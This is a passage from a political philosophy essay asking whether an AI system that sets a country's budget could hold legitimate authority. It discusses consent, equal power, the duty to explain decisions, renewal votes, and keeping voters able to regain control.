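One objection he answers is that people wouldn't *deem* a government legitimate if they took no part in it. This concerns legitimacy in fact, and it may well be true, since good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, notes that social media companies made it far easier for people to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri argues that a perfectly benevolent AI system could meet the same reaction. Even universal acceptance,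 though, wouldn't settle whether the system had legitimacy in right.

### If equal power creates it

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that justice requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, and they tend to favour their own interests without noticing. A government must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can see. When people disagree about nearly everything else, only an equal say in making the law can show them that it does. Someone who overrides their decision puts his own judgement above everyone else's.

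An AI system might pass this test without giving anyone a vote on policy, if it published exactly how much each group gained from its budget. Sætra's point about equal exclusion supports this. But someone would have to choose how to measure those gains, and that choice would settle the question people disagree about. If the system measured income, people with chronic illnesses could say that it ignored their greater needs, and healthy people on low wages could make a similar complaint if it measured health.

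Christiano's view also gives a counterexample to premise 4. Suppose voters freely authorise a system whose objective gives no weight to the health of an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of the population, and they can withdraw the authorisation whenever they like. The system would be legitimate under premise 4, but Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority when it denies some citizens their basic rights or equal standing.

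Niko Kolodny traces the value of democracy to relations between people. In "Rule Over None II" (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a complaint when someone's power over them makes them that person's inferiors. Giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions removes the complaint, because nobody then ranks above anyone else.

The budget system may make some people inferior to others if only some of them can choose its objective. Otherwise, a defender could compare it to a lottery for school places, which makes nobody inferior, and claim that it gets better results. Voters have equal power when they vote to give a supplier sole control of the settings, but they lose it once that vote is counted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* makes a related argument about international bodies. It assumes that legitimacy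 needs at least a democratic minimum, and concludes that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would make those bodies less legitimate.

Both views neglect results, which also seem to matter. A perfectly equal procedure that repeatedly led to famine would have a weak claim to anyone's obedience.

### From "expert" to "boss"

Estlund's own account combines fairness with results. He grants that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know more of the answers than others. But he rejects the step from "expert" to "boss", since someone can be right about the budget without having the authority to decide it. In Estlund's view, power over people needs a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. No group of experts can offer one, because a reasonable citizen could suspect that any group chosen for its education shares biases nobody has yet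 identified. Majority rule doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's, so it avoids this objection. Estlund also requires it to do better than choosing at random.

Critics of Estlund's requirement ask who counts as qualified. No government meets it if unreasonable people count, and meeting it proves nothing if only people who already accept democracy do. The requirement is most useful where doubts are plainly reasonable, as they would be about a budget system trained on a century of unequal spending.

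Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends the argument from experts to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" for government organised around algorithms that structure how people can take part. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in decisions and to comprehend them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He compares the result with an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The staff understand that the aim is to save space, but they can't find anything without directions from the software.

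Danaher thinks citizens under a program that looks for tax evaders must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses as well as know its aim. He doesn't conclude that governments should scrap such programs, because they can recover unpaid tax and may be less biased than officials. But he doubts that the obvious remedies would work on their own. Human reviewers may be unable to understand the system. If only specialists can, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back Estlund's problem. Giving each citizen a personal AI adviser might only teach people to defer to it. Danaher takes this worry from chess teams that paired people with computers, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often.

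Sætra answers that citizens don't understand how their present governments work either. Danaher anticipated this reply and says that an existing fault is no reason to accept a worse one. Sætra's comparison is fair if everything else stays equal, but a finance minister who can't explain her forecasts can at least be questioned, voted out and replaced by someone with other advisers.

### Explanations for the whole public

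Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. Volkov argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to something else, such as a breach of the public's rights or of a ruler's obligations. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov therefore concludes that the standards philosophers apply to human rulers have less force against algorithms, and that critics need a new argument.

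One answer is that the obligations belong to the people who use the system. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return, and treats AI as something that gives *some people* more of it. His example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. The head of the company that owns it could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Before, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

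Lazar thinks that people who govern must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community can work out whether those in power govern legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the public as a whole and to the individuals their decisions affect. A feeling of understanding doesn't meet the requirement, because believers in conspiracy theories have that too. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what Lazar's explanations must cover: the rules behind decisions, whether the training data were appropriate evidence, how robust the process is, and whether it can reach the right decisions for the right reasons.

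Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari reach a similar standard for public agencies, and Abiri adopts it. Under this standard, an agency has to connect its decision to the facts and the law in a way that the people affected can follow. If it can't, the decision lacks democratic legitimacy even when the outcome is correct, because nobody can tell whether the agency is doing what the legislature asked.

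Some kinds of explanation would do little for the public. A program could tell a rejected applicant that she would have received housing benefit if her income had been €40 a month lower. This may help her next time, but she still wouldn't know whether the income limit is fair or who chose it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that such explanations and technical disclosure both leave citizens dependent in problematic ways. It proposes justifying the whole system by standards set by a political process.

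For a closed clinic in the invented country, such a justification could be short. Keeping the clinic open costs €70,000 for each year of life it adds, and parliament has set the limit at €50,000. Anyone who objects then knows what to challenge and how their own member of parliament voted. Nobody has to understand how the model works internally, so Danaher's standard of comprehension may be easier to meet than he expected. But an independent auditor would have to confirm that the system closes clinics because of the €50,000 limit and not for some other reason.

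These arguments count against premise 4 as stated, but none refutes it entirely. A more defensible version is that power is legitimate when a people has freely authorised it and can withdraw that authorisation, and when the power also respects citizens as equals, gives no group special control over its objective, and is open to public checking. An AI system that governed better than any parliament could meet all of these conditions, but governing better would not be enough to meet them.

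### Approval before, during and after

The effect of approval depends on when voters give it. Before a system takes over, voters can refuse it, so their approval can authorise the government to go ahead. While the system is running, a renewal vote can extend that authorisation and shows whether the arrangement still suits people. When voters approve of something the government has already done, they are judging it, because it is too late to give permission.

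If a surgeon replaces a patient's knee without asking, she may be delighted with the result. She can forgive him and decide not to sue, but he still had no right to operate. If later approval were enough, a government could install a system without a vote and count on it being popular five years later. It would then have a strong reason to spend those years promoting the system and disparaging the alternatives. Approval produced that way wouldn't count under Williams's principle. The people most harmed might also have died or emigrated before anyone asked them.

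The law sometimes lets later approval authorise an earlier act. If an agent buys a car for a client without permission, the client can ratify the purchase, and courts will generally treat it as authorised from the start. But the client must normally know the important facts and be free to refuse the car, and ratification can't take away rights that other people acquired in the meantime.

The forced country could meet a similar standard when its system comes up for renewal after five years. Suppose the government publicly gives up any power to punish districts for their votes, officials have an alternative budget ready, and 70% vote yes. That vote would authorise the system from then on, but it wouldn't show that the government had the right to impose the previous five budgets. People who lost out under them could still ask for compensation.

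If a flawed start made a government permanently illegitimate, almost no state would be legitimate. The United States, for example, adopted its constitution without the votes of enslaved people or of almost any women. Later generations' approval was not enough to make it legitimate. The excluded groups also won the vote and could use it to change the law. People governed by a budget system with a flawed start likewise need the power to change it, and changing it is harder if nobody can write a budget without it.

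### A unanimous vote, and a generation that remembers nothing else

Suppose all 7.5 million eligible voters in the open country study the plan for a year and then vote for it. This is about as much consent as consent theorists could require, and they would not have to justify governing an outvoted minority. Raz and Brennan would still ask whether the system governs well. Christiano and Kolodny would ask what the voters had agreed to, and would have little to object to if everyone kept an equal power to change the objective.

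A unanimous vote to let the supplier alone set the objective is a harder case. People may accept a lower standing, as a monk does when he vows to obey his abbot. But a monk can leave, and his vow doesn't bind his neighbours' children. If 110,000 people turn 18 each year and the electorate stays the same size, about 1.1 million voters will have had no part in the decision after ten years, and such voters will be the majority after about 35 years. The decision was unanimous only among those who could vote at the time, so even here the system needs renewal votes.

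Suppose it is forty years after the handover, and nobody under 50 can remember a budget that people wrote. The system has done well, the press is free, and 90% approve. The system has authority over most of these people by Raz's test. A consent theorist would have to say that the younger ones have not authorised it, unless they have had a renewal vote with a real alternative.

It would be unfair to dismiss people's approval of AI government just because they have known nothing else, since most citizens of old democracies have only lived under democracy. But those citizens regularly replace their governments, so they have some experience of choosing. People who have only ever seen one AI write the budget lack that experience.

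The country could partly make up for this with a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a representative sample of citizens before and after they learn about an issue and debate it in small groups. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result is hypothetical, because it shows what the public *would* think if it had the same opportunity. If support stayed near 90% after participants had examined budgets made by people, that would be good evidence that the support didn't come simply from unfamiliarity with the older arrangement. If it fell to 55%, parliament would know that the 90% rested largely on habit. The poll couldn't authorise anything, as a renewal vote could, but either result would help voters prepare for that vote.

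### Legitimate, but out of the voters' hands

Even a legitimate handover can involve a loss of democratic control, and an illegitimate one can leave control intact.

| | Voters keep control | Voters lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | The open country | A three-year emergency grant that voters can't cancel early |
| **Not legitimate** | A cabinet installs the system unlawfully, but parliament can still switch it off | The government forces the system through, then lets its budget officials go |

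In the emergency case, a country facing a debt crisis holds a fair vote and agrees to let the system write three budgets that nobody may overrule. The budget office keeps its staff, and the power returns to parliament on a fixed date. Voters lose control of the budget for three years. Yet everyone had an equal say, the reasons were public, and nearly all the people who agreed to the grant will still be there when it ends. Mill accepted something similar for a free nation in extreme danger. Premise 4 doesn't cover this case, because voters can't withdraw the power early, but it describes only one way for power to be legitimate.

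Whether a government can stay legitimate after its citizens lose control of it depends on what gives it the right to rule. If that right comes from good results, a superb system could be legitimate for centuries while citizens had no control at all. But a lasting loss of control would almost always be a loss of legitimacy too if the right to rule comes from citizens having equal power. Pettit would go further, since he thinks a government is legitimate only if its people share control of it.

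The difference affects what people should do. A tax inspector in the emergency country who dislikes the system's second budget ought to apply it anyway, because the grant was legitimate. If a taxpayer complained, she would also be right to tell him that nobody he had elected could change the budget until the third year was over.
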